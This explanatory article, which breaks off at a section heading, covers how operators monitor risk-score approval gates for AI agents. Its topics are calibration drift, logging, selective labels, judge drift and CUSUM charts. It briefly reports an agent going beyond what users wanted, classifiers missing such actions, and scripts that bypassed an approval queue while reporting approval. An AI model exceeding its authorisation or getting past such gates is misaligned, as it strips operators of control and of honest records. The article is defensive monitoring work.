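# Deciding from logged outcomes when fixed AI safety thresholds need revision

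## Fixed safety thresholds and how they go out of date

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending emails, editing files, running commands or changing database records. Some of these actions do harm, and people cannot check all of them beforehand, so operators put each proposed action through a gate before it runs. A scoring model gives the action a risk score, and the gate compares that score with a fixed cut-off. The action runs immediately unless its score is above the cut-off, in which case it waits until a person approves it.

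Safety thresholds tend to stay where their designers set them while the agent, its users and its surroundings change. The operator builds up a log of what the agent did and how it turned out, and has to tell from that log when a threshold no longer works, without changing it every time something goes wrong.

### How the gate works

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a gate of this kind. Its guard model reads a proposed action together with the task and the agent's earlier steps, and assigns probabilities to three decisions: execute, ask a person, or refuse. If refusal is the most probable, the gate blocks the action. Otherwise it divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask", and runs the action if the result reaches a threshold. Unlike in a risk score, a high value means safe. The threshold that best balanced needless questions against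 missed ones was 0.78 for a password store, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Operators set the threshold by hand, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good one for a new setting may take some trial and tuning.

A lower cut-off sends more prompts to human reviewers, who may then read each one less well, so asking a person about nearly everything may not be safest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but that would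 not explain the fall within a session.

Suppose an office agent handles mail, calendars and shared documents for a company. Each day it runs 1,000 actions without approval because their risk scores are at or below 0.02. These scores average 0.005, so the scoring model predicts about five harmful actions a day. Reviewers fully check a random sample of 100 of these actions each day. Each verdict, harmful or not, is an outcome label. If the scores are right, reviewers should find about one harmful action every two days.

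The company wants to detect a doubling of the odds of harm. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, and for small probabilities, doubling the odds almost doubles the probability. After a doubling, an average probability of harm of 0.5% becomes just under 1%, or about ten harmful actions a day. An action that scores exactly 0.02 would then have a 3.9% chance of doing harm.

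### Tolerated risk and cut-off

The example uses 2% in two ways. The company has decided that no action with more than a 2% chance of harm should run without approval. This tolerated risk is a value judgement that weighs possible harm to clients and colleagues against the cost and delay of review. The company has also set its gate to hold every action that scores above 0.02. This cut-off is an engineering setting, and it enforces the tolerated risk only as long as a score of 0.02 means a 2% chance of harm.

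Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make a similar distinction for much larger decisions, such as whether to release a new model. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. A capability threshold is something a model can do that should trigger extra safeguards, and it serves as a proxy for risk because it is easier to measure. Other industries state the risk they tolerate as a number. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An accident record can show that a particular aircraft fails to meet the one-in-a-billion limit, but not that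 the limit itself accepts the wrong amount of risk.

Two designs for AI agents also set the acceptable risk before the threshold. If an operator chose the threshold first, it would determine how much risk they accepted. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) starts from a risk budget, which is the expected number of rule-breaking tasks an organisation will tolerate. Engineers then choose the scores at which the system allows, pauses or blocks an action so as to stay within that budget. In *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for agents that use software tools, the operator sets a target risk and then picks the largest threshold whose estimated risk on past runs, after a correction, is below the target.

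Suppose the office agent's reviewers find, over many months, that actions scored near 0.02 do harm 4% of the time. The gate is then allowing actions with twice the risk the company agreed to accept. This finding gives the company no reason to reconsider the 2% limit itself. If the odds of harm have doubled at every score, lowering the cut-off to about 0.01 restores that limit.

People also can't decide from a measured error rate alone whether to accept it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that replaces the human approver. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Even an exact figure would not be enough. Anthropic itself points out that 17% is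 a large improvement for someone who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

### How thresholds fail

A risk score is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 2% of actions scored 2% turn out harmful. The match has to hold at each level of the score, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how language models choose between acting and passing a decision to a person. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true figure of 78%, but its estimates for individual kinds of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

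A gate fails when its score loses calibration. If the scores are one percentage point too low, a cut-off of 0.02 lets through actions with a true risk of 3%. The usual measures of a classifier may not reveal this, because calibration can drift while overall accuracy stays stable, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes. If the odds of harm double for every action the office agent takes, the order of the actions by risk doesn't change, so any measure of how well the score ranks them stays about the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers small, fast decision models, says that calibration generally degrades faster than accuracy when the data change, and warns that this silently undermines safety gates.

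Drift is a change over time in the system, its users, its surroundings or its labels that alters how scores relate to outcomes. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives a common classification of the underlying changes, which applies to the office agent as follows.

- In covariate shift, the mix of actions changes, but an action with given features is as likely to do harm as before. The company might start using the agent for payroll as well as for meeting invitations.
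- In prior probability shift, harmful actions become more common but look the same as earlier harmful actions. A wave of emails with planted instructions could have this effect. The right correction adds one constant to the logarithm of the odds at every score, and for a doubling of the odds that constant is 0.69.
- In concept shift, the same action comes to have a different chance of harm. Saving a draft to a shared folder is harmless until the company opens the folder to clients.

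A change in the mix of actions can do damage in two ways. First, even if every score stays correct, more actions may sit close to the cut-off. If the average score of the unapproved actions rises from 0.5% to 1.2%, the company gets twelve harmful actions a day instead of five, though no single action exceeds the tolerated risk. Second, the scores can become miscalibrated. Suppose half the actions scored 1% are invitations that do harm 0.2% of the time, and half are file transfers that do harm 1.8% of the time, so the score is right on average. If transfers grow to nine tenths of the group, actions with that score do harm 1.64% of the time. This is why Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, treats calibration as a property of a score on a particular population of cases. A score calibrated on one population is unlikely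 to stay calibrated on another.

Medicine has more experience with this kind of decay. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) attributes lost calibration in clinical models to changes in patient populations, disease prevalence, measurement and working practices. It adds that clinicians may change their behaviour in response to the model's output. Each of these causes has a counterpart in an office. Changes in measurement are easy to overlook. If reviewers become stricter about what counts as harm, the logged harm rate rises even though the agent's behaviour has not changed.

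A change in the cost of harm may not appear in the log at all. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, with calibrated probabilities, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to act without human review when the chance of being wrong is at most c_l/c_w, where c_l is the cost of a review and c_w the cost of a wrong action. A limit of 2% fits a mistake that costs 50 times as much as a review. If the company takes on medical records and a typical mistake now costs 100 times as much as a review, the limit should fall to 1%, even if every score is perfectly calibrated. The tolerated risk itself is then out of date, and people have to change it. Few organisations would derive it from a cost ratio alone; Koessler and colleagues count fairness and human rights among the principles that may shape it.

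Finally, the threshold may have been wrong from the start. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models, which screen text for unsafe content, and finds that some of the strongest classifiers give rather unreliable probabilities. Even the best-calibrated model had an average calibration error of 0.0875. An error that large near 0.02 would make a 2% cut-off meaningless, though the average covers the whole scale and may not describe that region. There can also be too little test data to set a cut-off. In *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for tool-using agents, validation data favoured cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.10 on a risk score for the agent's plans. But the defaults of 0.75 and 0.70 did equally well on the main measure in a test set of only about 64 cases.

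Designers may also set a cut-off using data that differs from the prompts the detector will receive. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety rules. They set cut-offs so that each detector would flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, one detector flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. The error was on the side of caution, and a log would have shown it within days.

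### Why fix a limit in advance, and why let it move

The main reason to fix a limit in advance is that people judge a risk differently once they have something to gain from accepting it. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit set in advance prevents this. They also acknowledge a drawback, which is that the same incentives can lead people to lower the risk estimate until it falls under the limit. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) makes the related argument that monitoring rules leave less room for after-the-fact explanations if analysts write them down before seeing the data.

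The argument for revising thresholds starts from how little anyone knows when setting them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe an unresolved tension between specifying objectives early and revising them continuously. They ask when an organisation can be confident that it knows enough to set objectives for a system that keeps changing. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum about the human-oversight rules in the EU's AI Act, goes further and argues that a gate must update its calibration as outcomes come in. Otherwise its risk estimates will go wrong as tools change and users probe the system. The post promotes a particular piece of software, but its argument does not depend on that software.

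These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different numbers. Hindsight and self-interest are reasons to keep the tolerated risk fixed, while drift is a reason to move the cut-off so that the tolerated risk stays at the level people chose. But a looser cut-off looks much the same in a configuration file whether someone changed it to correct a score or because they gave in to pressure. The difference is even harder to see when cut-offs adjust automatically after each outcome.

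### Ordinary variation and real change

Factories faced the statistical side of this problem a century ago. In the early 1920s, engineers at the Bell telephone company noticed that adjusting a production process after every defect made the product more variable. In 1924 Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs proposed the control chart, which plots a measurement over time around a centre line, often the average from a reference period, with limits three standard deviations above and below. Engineers treat points within the limits as ordinary variation and leave the process alone. They treat a point outside the limits as an alarm and look for a cause. The limits are based on how the process normally behaves, not on what customers will accept, so a stable process can still produce too many bad parts.

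Shewhart's basic chart evaluates each point separately, so it catches large jumps well but is slow to detect small, lasting shifts. In 1954 E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, so many slightly bad results can add up to an alarm. The total resets to zero whenever it would turn negative. A version of CUSUM can track the calibration of a risk score.

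In every such monitor, reducing false alarms, which occur when nothing has changed, increases detection delay, the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. The office agent's reviewers find no harmful action on 61% of days when the scores are right, and on 37% of days after the odds of harm have doubled, so a single day's result is weak evidence. Over ten days they should find about five harmful actions if nothing has changed and about ten after a doubling. A rule that raises an alarm at ten or more goes off in about 3% of unchanged ten-day periods but misses the doubling in 46% of the periods that follow it. Raising the alarm at eight or more reduces the misses to about 22% but increases the false alarms to about 13%. Weak changes take a long time to detect even with better methods. The calibration monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) caught a gradually spreading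 drift in 96% of trials, but after an average delay of 1,919 observations, or about 19 days at 100 reviews a day.

Two quantities describe a monitor's false alarms when nothing has changed. The average run length is the mean number of observations before a false alarm, which is about 370 for Shewhart's three-standard-deviation limits and normally distributed data. The second quantity is the probability of at least one false alarm over the monitor's whole life, which rises with repeated checking. In simulations for *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), the false-alarm rate of a test rose from 5% to 21% when analysts looked ten times and acted on the first rejection.

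Both quantities also depend on a reference that resembles real traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that a common drift test gave 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed production traffic until it was recalibrated on representative data.

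## What the action log must record

A monitor can use only what the company recorded when each action reached the gate, and most missing details can't be reconstructed later. The log therefore needs one entry for every action the office agent proposes, including those that never ran.

| Field | What the company cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Risk score | Compare predicted harm with observed harm |
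| Cut-off in force | Know which scores the gate let through at the time |
| Versions of the agent's model, the scoring model, their prompts and the tools | Separate evidence about the present system from evidence about an earlier one |
| Action class, such as email or file transfer | Notice a change in the mix, or harm confined to one class |
| What happened: ran unreviewed, ran after approval, ran after a person changed it, or never ran | Tell the agent's own results from the reviewers' |
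| Probability of an audit | Make the audited actions represent the rest |
| Outcome label, with "not yet known" as a separate value | Measure harm at all |
| Who or what assigned the label, and which version | Tell a change in the agent from a change in the judge |
| Times of the action, the harm and the label | Compare actions of the same age, and work out what a stricter gate would have prevented |

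Published lists cover much of what the log must record. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on AI agent security, gives a sample entry with the decision, the outcome and the policy version that authorised the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds the versions of the model and its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and any time a person overrode the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a checklist for hiring software that includes whether the log records calls to outside models and the versions of those models that responded.

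Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2028 for regulated products. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

### Actions that leave no entry

A log can omit actions even if every entry has all the required fields. Signatures and similar protections can prove that nobody altered an entry, but they can't reveal an action that was never logged. Zhao's test for completeness compares the agent's log with a record that the agent does not write. For email, this could be the log of the mail gateway that every outgoing message must pass through.

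Suppose 50 of the office agent's actions a day bypass the gate through an old script, and 10% of them do harm. Analysis of the log would miss all five of these harmful actions. That is as many as the scoring model predicts for all 1,000 logged actions.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an approval queue in Jarmak's own system that was supposed to hold certain actions until a person approved them. An audit found scripts that let actions through whenever a required component was missing, so the system could report an approval step that an action had bypassed. A second check in Jarmak's systems also stopped working when a program it relied on was absent. The remedy is to remove components on purpose in a contained test environment and see whether the checks still work.

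### Evidence belongs to one version

A track record applies only to the configuration that produced it. Jarmak argues that changing the model, the prompts or the harness reopens the question the record was meant to settle. A new model may propose different actions, and the old calibration may not hold for them. A record is also limited to the class of action it covers, so hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords.

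The log must record small changes too. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which covers agents in banks, treats an edit to the system prompt as a change of model. It recommends storing a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each approved prompt and checking the prompt in use against it at every call. A mismatch suspends the agent until someone has reviewed the change. This works for a company's own prompts, but a supplier can also change a model without changing its name, so the log must include the most exact version identifier the supplier gives.

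Some logged outcomes can still be used after a change of model. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) replay logged tasks under a proposed change up to the first step at which the new system would act differently. If it would act as logged throughout, the old outcome still counts. The method assumes that nothing else has changed, and the log must include inputs and random seeds so that the model can repeat its choices exactly. Longer tasks are less likely to match the log throughout. If the new system had a 95% chance of matching at each step, independently of the other steps, only about 60% of ten-step tasks would match from start to finish.

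Under a strict rule about versions, the company would collect only about 700 audits per version if it edited its prompts every week. It would expect three or four harmful actions among them, too few for a useful comparison. It would do better to group its edits into a few releases a year.

### Choosing and freezing the reference period

The reference period should cover a single version of the system and at least one full business cycle, including the payroll run at the end of the month. The company should fix the dates before looking at the outcomes, and wait for the outcome labels to arrive before computing a harm rate. If it picks an unusually quiet month, ordinary months will later look like deterioration. If it picks an unusually bad month, it could miss real deterioration later.

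The length of the reference period matters because the reference harm rate is an estimate. At 100 audits a day and a harm rate of 0.5%, thirty days give 3,000 audits and about 15 harmful actions, which is consistent with a true rate from 0.28% to 0.82%. Ninety days give about 45 harmful actions and narrow the range to between 0.36% and 0.67%. Ninety days is a long wait, and rarer harms would need far more data.

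Before approving a reference period, the company must check that its level of harm is acceptable. It should then store a fixed copy of the reference data with the dates, versions and labelling rules, because a reference that moves forward with new data can miss slow drift. If the odds of harm rise by 6% a month, they double in a year, but a comparison with the previous month shows only a 6% rise. A new reference period begins after each approved change of version.

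### Held actions have no outcome of their own

The gate determines which outcomes the company can observe, which creates the selective-labels problem. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this problem for machine learning in 2017, and medical researchers have long known a closely related one called verification bias. A diagnostic test looks more or less accurate than it is if doctors carry out the definitive examination only on selected patients.

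Suppose 60 of the office agent's actions a day score between 0.02 and 0.03, so the gate holds them. Reviewers refuse the 10 that look worst and approve the other 50. The approved actions do harm 1% of the time, well below the tolerated 2%, so a manager proposes raising the cut-off to 0.03. If the refused actions would have done harm 10% of the time, though, the rate for all 60 would be 2.5%, and the higher cut-off would break the limit.

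Statistical adjustment often can't make up for the missing outcomes of refused actions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) stresses that the decision-maker may have information that the log lacks. For example, a reviewer might refuse an email because a colleague mentioned at lunch that the client had left. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even without such hidden information. If reviewers refuse every transfer to an outside account, for instance, an analyst has no completed transfers to weight more heavily.

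Retraining the scoring model on only the actions that ran can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of a model with one adjustable number. Training on all the data moves that number to one end of its permitted range, while training on only the accepted cases moves it to the other. Nothing in the example changes over time, so the hard threshold alone causes the error.

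They suggest assuming the worst within stated limits. If the company knows nothing about its ten refused actions, anywhere from none to all of them would have done harm, and the harm rate for the whole band lies between 0.8% and 17.5%. If experts can defend a range of 5% to 20% for the refused actions, the rate for the band lies between 1.7% and 4.2%. This narrower range still would not justify a looser cut-off, but the company can see from it how much the missing evidence matters.

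Tightening a threshold is easier, because the log already contains the outcomes of actions that a stricter gate would have stopped, but the log must also record when in a task the harm happened. Zhao and Xu's group give the example of a task with four steps, scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that ends a task at the first score above 0.94 would have stopped it at the third step. This would have prevented harm at the fourth step but not at the second. A log that records only that the task did harm can't be used to tell these cases apart, however many tasks it contains. In their experiments, leaving out the timing raised the highest harm rate they had to allow for by up to 2.5 times.

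They therefore advise operators to collect logs under the most permissive gate that is safe, then use those logs to work out what stricter gates would have blocked. This works when a refusal ends the task, but an agent that can try again may do something that isn't in the log.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

The company could run a few randomly chosen held actions without approval. This would give clean data, but it would break the rule that nothing above the tolerated risk runs unreviewed. Running the actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, avoids that. Zhao and colleagues tested this idea with an agent that ran commands on a computer. They could not tell from a log of 7,200 tasks whether either of two proposed gates was acceptable, because both gates let the agent retry. When they restored saved states and reran only the tasks that each gate would have blocked,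 they reached the same decisions as live tests with half the agent calls.

The restored copy of the environment has to behave like the original. If a gate would block 10% of tasks, and the copy changes the probability of any outcome in those tasks by at most five percentage points, the overall harm estimate can be off by up to half a percentage point. For an agent with a harm rate of 0.5%, that error is as large as the harm rate itself. In the experiments, restarting from a clean workspace instead of the shared one gave wrong predictions, and so did telling the agent about the gate. In office work, no client reads an email sent in a sandbox, so someone still has to judge what would have happened.

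Doctors face the same task when a treatment decision prevents them from seeing whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions separately on patients with known outcomes and on patients whose outcomes experts had to estimate. The office log should also keep known outcomes separate from estimates. A reviewer's opinion about a refused transfer is useful, but the log should never record it as the outcome of a transfer that ran.

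The company can audit a random sample of the actions that ran without approval. Some actions can be more likely to be selected than others, as long as the log records each action's probability of selection. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle in a system that sends every doubtful decision to an expert and spot-checks the others with a small fixed probability. Each error found is weighted by one divided by its probability of selection, so an error found at a 5% audit rate counts as 20 errors.

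Suppose the office reviewers want to know more about actions close to the cut-off. Over 20 days they audit half of the actions that score between 0.01 and 0.02, and 5% of those that score lower. This takes 95 audits a day, slightly fewer than before.

| Score | Actions run | Audited | Harmful actions found | Weight | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01 | 18,000 | 900 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
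| 0.01 to 0.02 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,900 | 19 | | 110 |

Without weights, 19 harmful actions in 1,900 audits give a harm rate of 1%, twice the predicted 0.5%, and the company might conclude that the odds of harm had doubled. With weights, the estimate is 110 harmful actions in 20,000, or 0.55%, close to the prediction. The unweighted rate is higher only because a larger share of the risky actions was audited.

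The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 39 harmful actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 0.9%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the four findings that each count for 20. A uniform sample of the same size would have measured the overall rate slightly better, with a standard error of about 32. But it would have included only 190 actions near the cut-off, probably with about three harmful ones among them, and actions near the cut-off matter most for deciding whether 0.02 is in the right place.

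A very low audit rate weakens the evidence even when the calculations are correct. In the simplest method that Gibbs and colleagues analyse, one part of the guaranteed error margin is inversely proportional to the audit rate, so halving the rate doubles it. They also assume the auditor is always right.

### When oversight changes the outcome

People who review actions also improve them. A reviewer who corrects an email's recipient before approving it prevents a harm that the score had correctly predicted. If the log records only "approved" and "harmless", an analyst will conclude that the score was too high. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query after correcting its target. The approval rate is 100%, although the agent alone would keep making the same mistake.

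*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect, known as performativity, in a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors who trust the model schedule early follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. If the appointments help, fewer of these patients return, and the model's warnings look wrong because doctors acted on them.

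In the simulations, patients' risk changed suddenly at the 500th patient. A monitor that ignored the follow-up appointments raised the alarm first when the change affected everyone, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors started using it, but it was among the slowest in other settings. Assigning appointments at random removed the bias but did not always speed up detection. Detection was faster when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slower when it affected patients without one, because randomisation had made that group smaller.

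Once the researchers had accounted for the appointments, the monitor that did best was one that compared predicted with observed risk, given the treatment each patient received, and looked for subgroups in which the predictions were too extreme. It worked about as well without randomisation, but this assumes that the log contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome, which nobody can verify from the log. There are also fewer exceptions to learn from when doctors follow a good model more closely.

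This problem is mostly absent below the cut-off, because nobody intervenes before the office agent's action runs. Above it, the log must include both the agent's original proposal and whatever the reviewer changed. Audits can also interfere with outcomes. If an auditor recalls a misdirected email before the client opens it, the label should still be "harmful", with a note that someone repaired the mistake.

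### Labels that arrive late or never settle

The log must record the date of each label, because some harm takes longer to appear than others. An audit may give a verdict the same day, but a wrong clause in a contract may cause no trouble until a dispute months later. If reviewers learn of only 60% of harmful actions within a week, the most recent week will always look 40% safer than it was. With label dates, the company can either wait until labels are complete, which delays every alarm, or compare only labels that arrived within a week of the action, in both the recent and reference periods. The log should add later verdicts to the original action without erasing earlier ones, so that analysts can repeat the comparison.

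Other labels never become certain. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) distinguish whether an agent's action stayed within a budget, which can be determined afterwards, from whether it did what the user wanted, which cannot. Nobody can observe what the user had in mind, and later complaints or approvals depend partly on how things turned out. Bhatia and Neuman argue that such feedback measures what users will tolerate. The company should therefore record broken rules and user dissatisfaction as separate labels. Complaints may fall only because people have become used to the agent's mistakes.

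### When the judge changes

Many companies use a second language model as a judge to label outcomes, and its supplier can update it without notice. An apparent rise in harm may then come from a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to distinguish this from a real rise in harm.

Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one of these items at regular intervals. Because the items and their human scores stay the same, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores can only come from the judge.

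One monitor then tracks the quality of new outputs while another tracks the gap on the anchors. Each uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that people can check at any time without raising the false-alarm probability. If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none". If the anchor monitor raises one, the verdict is "judge", unless the quality monitor raised one earlier by more than a set number of items, called the guard window. If the quality monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor raises none before the window has passed, the verdict is "system". The wait is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs and can set off the quality monitor first.

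Li tested the method on two collections, HelpSteer2 (assistant responses) and TL;DR (summaries). For each condition, such as a changed judge alone or with a worse system, Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items on each collection, with the change at item 300. In the main set-up, Li used 200 anchors and rescored one after every five items.

In the first test, a newer version of the judge scored slightly more generously. The method returned "judge" in all 60 streams on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, and the other ten ended with "none". It never attributed the change to the system, but this is weak evidence because the quality monitor detects only falling scores, and a more generous judge raises them. Detection took about 500 items.

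The harder test kept the same judge but gave it a stricter scoring prompt. Each collection had 120 streams. In 60 of them only the judge changed, and in the other 60 the system also got worse. Under the rule, "judge" is the correct verdict in both cases, because a changed judge makes the quality alarm unreliable. With a guard window of 300 items, the verdict was correct in 110 of 120 streams on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR, where the new prompt shifted the scores further. With a window of 50 items, the method wrongly identified the system as the cause in 29 of the HelpSteer2 streams.

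Li also tried a common alternative, a rolling z-test, which compares recent gaps with the baseline after every new observation. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms in 75% of HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of TL;DR streams. The anchor monitor raised false alarms in 3% of such streams on both datasets.

The main set-up cost about 64% as much as having the judge score every output with the short guard window, and 68% to 71% as much with the long one on HelpSteer2. A version that cost 21% as much missed most real declines in quality. Even the main set-up detected only 41 of 60 such declines on HelpSteer2, against 56 of 60 on TL;DR. Cutting back on anchors is also risky. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes to the system when they came entirely from the judge. After a verdict of "judge", the company still doesn't know whether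 its agent got worse at the same time.

The same idea should work for the office agent's human reviewers, who may also become stricter. The company could add old actions with agreed verdicts to the daily queue unmarked, about 20 a day at Li's rate. It would have to choose them deliberately, since 200 actions drawn at random would include only about one harmful action. It would also have to replace them from time to time, because people, unlike a model called afresh each time, may remember a case. If the company decides to count something new as harm, it has to relabel the whole set, or the monitor will flag reviewers for following the new policy.

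## Charting calibration with a cumulative sum

Each audited entry pairs a risk score p with an outcome label y, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not. One pair is almost no evidence about whether the scores are still accurate, since even if they are, about 1 in 200 actions scored 0.5% should do harm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) converts each pair into a small positive or negative number and keeps a running total.

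### Scoring one outcome

The chart compares two explanations of an outcome. In the first, the score is calibrated, so the probability of harm is p. In the second, the odds of harm are δ times what the score implies. Multiplying the original odds, p/(1 − p), by δ and converting back to a probability gives

q = δp / (1 − p + δp).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed outcome under the second explanation, divided by its probability under the first. For a harmful action this is q/p, which simplifies to δ/(1 − p + δp). For a harmless one it is (1 − q)/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(1 − p + δp). The ratios of independent outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add. Taking the natural logarithm gives one formula for both cases:

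W = y ln δ − ln(1 − p + δp).

The office company wants to detect a doubling of the odds, so δ is 2. For an audited action with a score of 0.005, a harmful outcome adds ln 2 − ln 1.005, or about 0.688, and a harmless one subtracts about 0.005, so 138 harmless outcomes at that score cancel one harmful one.

If the scores are right, two days of audits typically contain one harmful action and 199 harmless ones, which lowers the total by about 0.30, or 0.15 a day. After the rate of harmful actions doubles, a typical day has one harmful action and 99 harmless ones, which raises the total by about 0.19.

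### Adding up and resetting

The chart's running total S starts at zero. After each outcome, it becomes

S = max(0, previous S + W),

and the chart raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level. Here is an invented run of 503 audits, all with a score of 0.005. The last column shows the same sum without the reset.

| Audits | Outcomes | Change | S | Sum without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 60 harmless | −0.299 | 0 | −0.299 |
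| 61 | 1 harmful | +0.688 | 0.688 | 0.389 |
| 62–101 | 40 harmless | −0.200 | 0.489 | 0.189 |
| 102 | 1 harmful | +0.688 | 1.177 | 0.878 |
| 103–252 | 150 harmless | −0.748 | 0.429 | 0.129 |
| 253 | 1 harmful | +0.688 | 1.117 | 0.818 |
| 254–503 | 250 harmless | −1.247 | 0 | −0.429 |

There were three harmful actions in 503 audits, close to the 2.5 that the scores predict. S never rises above 1.18, and it returns to zero at audit 477 and stays there.

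Without the reset, good results would push the sum below zero, and later bad results would first have to bring it back up. After 30 days of calibrated scores, the plain sum would average about −4.6. If the odds of harm then doubled, it would take about 24 days to return to zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, describe this problem in a popular surgical chart that plots expected minus observed deaths and has no reset. In one of their simulated scenarios, six patients in a row died after a long ordinary period. At the next patient, the CUSUM was above its limit in all 10,000 runs, while the other chart was beyond its limit in 32%. The charts also differ in how they score outcomes and set limits, so the reset may not account for the whole gap.

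The reset also means nobody has to guess when a change began. S equals the largest sum the company could get by choosing its own starting point in the log, or zero if all those sums are negative. The last time S was zero is therefore the best-fitting start date for a change, which is useful when an inquiry begins. The test in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, by contrast, accumulates everything since deployment, so analysts have to restart it each month or quarter to follow drift.

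### What the optimality results prove

There are mathematical reasons to prefer this score and rule to the many others a chart could use. The CUSUM solves a problem that Lorden (1971) set out in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*. The problem is to find, among all rules whose average run length is at least some number γ, the one with the shortest average detection delay in the worst case. The worst case covers both the date of the change and everything observed before it. Some such criterion is necessary because no rule has the shortest delay for every possible date of change, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*.

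Lorden proved that the CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the best possible one approaches 1 as γ grows. Both delays are approximately (ln γ)/I for large γ, where I is the average increment per observation after the change. For the office agent, I is about 0.0019, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds roughly 1,200 audits to the delay. Moustakides (1986) then proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that the CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ, provided the alarm level gives an average run length of exactly γ.

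Both proofs assume that observations are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and another after it, and that the change is sudden and lasting. An agent's log fits these assumptions only roughly, because its scores differ from action to action, drift may be gradual, and δ is the company's guess. On the first problem, Steiner and Woodall say that the chart is optimal if all patients have the same risk and probably close to optimal otherwise.

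The worst case is also a pessimistic standard, because for the CUSUM it assumes that the change begins when S is at zero, and S will often be higher. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a 2009 comparison with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible start dates, whereas the CUSUM uses only the largest. The CUSUM had shorter delays for changes soon after monitoring began, but Shiryaev–Roberts had shorter delays for changes that came much later, so a company that expects years of stable operation might prefer it.

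### Adjusting for a changing mix

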